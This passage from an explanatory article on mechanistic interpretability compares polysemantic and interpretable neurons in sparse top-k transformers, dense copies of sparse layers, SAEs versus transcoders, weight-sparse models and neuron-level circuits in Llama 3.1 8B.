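|---|---|---|
| The most common feature | 0.607 | 0.367 |
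| The most common and the rarest | 0.587 | 0.400 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the neuron is on for half the inputs, because such a neuron carries the most information. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore works against detectors for single rare features, as the old remedies for dead units did.

Squared error offers no general protection, however. When the task is to reconstruct positions, the error depends on how far apart the positions are. Suppose there are four equally common clusters at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and two units, only one of which is active at a time. If each unit covers two neighbouring clusters, the average squared error is 0.25. If one unit covers only the cluster at 0 and the other covers the other three, the error is 15.2. K-means clustering minimizes this error, and SAEs also use a squared error.

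All of these examples have fewer available states than features, so at least one state has to represent several features under either loss. If a layer has enough neurons for every feature, giving each feature its own neuron reduces both losses to zero. The counterexample therefore doesn't show what happens in a sparse layer that wide.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained such a layer. Their model has five layers and represents each token with 256 numbers between layers. Each MLP block computes

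MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where TopK is the rule from Makhzani and Frey's autoencoders. They trained 35 versions on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The width ranged from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The main version has 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active for each token, so an average neuron is active for about one token in a thousand.

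To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron. Half of them did. Each score in the table is the average accuracy for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 0.500 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
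| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because the models have the same width and were trained on the same stories. Limiting the number of active neurons raised the score by 0.2, twice as much as widening the dense model from 256 to 8,192 neurons did. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand, including some weaker activations, and found a recognisable concept for each. One responded to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

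A top-k layer also avoids SoLU's problem with weak activities, because it sets a losing neuron's activity to exactly zero, and no later rescaling can restore it.

Every 1,000 steps, the training procedure reset neurons that had almost stopped firing. At this width, only 3.5 per cent of neurons were dead at the end of training. In the widest layers, with 16,384 neurons and eight active, 22.9 per cent were dead.

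Sparsity made prediction slightly worse, but extra width compensated for this. A formula fitted to all 35 models gives the loss as

1.696 M^(−0.038) K^(−0.015),

where M is the width divided by 256. According to this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Compared with a dense model, the price is higher, since the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. It also has to calculate the drive to all 8,192 neurons before it can select eight, so inactive neurons aren't free. Korznikov and colleagues hope that larger models can afford the extra width, but they have tested only this small one.

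### Reconciling the results of 2023 and 2026

Both groups trained language models with strict competition, but one found polysemantic neurons and the other found mostly interpretable ones. Width is a plausible reason, because the counterexample depends on a shortage of neurons, and the Sparse Transformer has 8,192 in each layer for the vocabulary and plots of children's stories. A direct test would compare the Sparse Transformer with a narrow model that also has eight active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained and released one with 256 neurons per layer, but their table of scores doesn't include it.

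Simple text probably helps for the same reason, because it contains fewer features to represent. It can't explain the difference between the sparse and dense models, since both were trained on the same stories. But a web-scale corpus might contain too many features for each to have its own neuron, even with 8,192 neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their model's features are mostly surface patterns, characters' states and story conventions, and that the model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

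The scoring method somewhat inflates scores for both kinds of model. It samples active examples in proportion to their strength, so weak activations are underrepresented. If a description fits a share s of the sampled active examples and none of the silent ones, the score is (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.866 requires s to be 0.73. If the described feature activates the neuron four times as strongly as everything else does, it needs to account for only about 40 per cent of the neuron's active tokens to reach that score. The score of 0.866 therefore does not establish that these neurons have only one feature each, although the same method gave dense neurons much lower scores.

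Another difference between the experiments is the number of active neurons. A single active neuron has to represent everything about the context that helps predict the next word, while eight active neurons can each represent part of it. Makhzani and Frey's autoencoders also stopped learning reusable parts of digits when too few units were active. The one-hot models may have failed partly because their competition was too strict.

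### A dense copy of a sparse layer

Researchers can use a layer with mostly interpretable neurons to study what happens to features when fewer neurons are available. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of the Sparse Transformer's 8,192-neuron layers. They used a squared-error loss and did not limit how many neurons could be active in the smaller layer. After training, its normalised error was 7.8 per cent.

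They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of this activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined responses to body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together" and expressions of time after "upon".

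The dense neurons' input and output weights resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This is good evidence that compression makes neurons polysemantic, and the features were learned from text rather than invented by an experimenter. It also shows that a squared-error loss doesn't prevent features from sharing neurons when neurons are scarce.

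However, the figure of 150 may be too high. Whenever one sparse neuron is active, up to seven others are active too, and the method also attributes the dense activity they cause to the first neuron. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons which often fire together have similar patterns in the dense layer. Two sparse neurons that always fired together would have identical averages, whatever the dense layer had learned.

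The sparse layer is also an unusually favourable test for SAEs, because its output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors with positive strengths, which is exactly the structure SAEs are designed for. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the correct dictionary size of 8,192 and limit of eight active units. They compared it with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself.

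| | Similarity to the true output vectors | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |

The similarity is the average cosine between each true vector and its closest match. The best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but was far from recovering the neurons. It explained most of the output with different vectors, although the correct ones were available. The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active units or the form of competition, so its advantage doesn't depend on copying the layer's exact design.

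Transcoders must learn which inputs activate a unit as well as what the unit adds to the output, and Korznikov and colleagues believe this extra constraint rules out many convenient but wrong solutions. This model had recognisable features in single neurons, but an SAE trained on the layer's output mostly missed their directions, so inferring a model's units from a sparse reconstruction can be misleading.

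### Few weights instead of few active neurons

Restricting connections can also favour particular axes, even without competition between neurons. If two neurons each copy one of two inputs, they need two non-zero weights, and rotating this code by 45 degrees raises the number to four. With 256 inputs and 256 neurons, the unrotated code needs 256 non-zero weights, while a typical rotated version needs all 65,536. A limit on the number of non-zero weights therefore rules out most rotated codes, if each feature in a layer depends on only a few features in the layer below.

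In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights were zero and found that the nonzero weights formed compact circuits for particular tasks, where a circuit is a set of components that together produce one behaviour. A weight with a clear role in one circuit may still do something else on other text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard weights that arise from superposition as a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

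Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on a broad sample of text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for recognising those tokens. A rule is good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes very little.

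For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the increase only to 0.009, a recovery of 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75. A rule that covers more than half of all tokens doesn't count. The strictest version of the test averages the score over ten samples of text that weren't used to write the rule.

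| Model | Zero weights | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's model, trained on Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and stories | | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in the number of weights. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, than this strictest test. Even on the higher figures, most non-zero weights have no short explanation.

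The difference between sparse and dense models also has a simpler cause than cleaner features. Removing one weight from a dense model rarely changes its predictions much, because many other weights contribute to the same result. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed their test, while the dense models had very few high-impact weights. The test determines when a connection matters, so it is only indirect evidence about how many features each neuron has.

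### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Recent work suggests that even ordinary neurons are more useful units than their mixed responses imply. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B predict "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The model was trained without any special rule for sparseness or competition.

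The method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's choice of verb, keeps the neurons with the largest contributions and replaces the activity of every other neuron with that neuron's average. The selected neurons are sufficient if the model still prefers the right verb, and necessary if it loses that preference when they are replaced instead. Averaged over four kinds of sentence, about 200 MLP neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits as small as those built from SAE units.

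Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers looked at the MLP block's output instead of its neurons. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates separately, so it has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many output coordinates as neurons for a comparable circuit. As with rotating AlexNet's units, nearly the same information is much harder to describe along different axes. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

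In another test, small groups of neurons represented steps in a chain of reasoning, such as identifying a city's state before naming the state's capital. Changing the activity of those neurons changed the model's answer.

These circuits show that the model's neurons are good axes for tracing what it does, even without competition between them, but not that each neuron has only one feature. About 200 neurons help distinguish singular from plural, and any of them could also help make unrelated distinctions in other text. The test sentences all follow a few templates, so a neuron that also responds to Korean or to legal citations would appear to detect only grammatical number.
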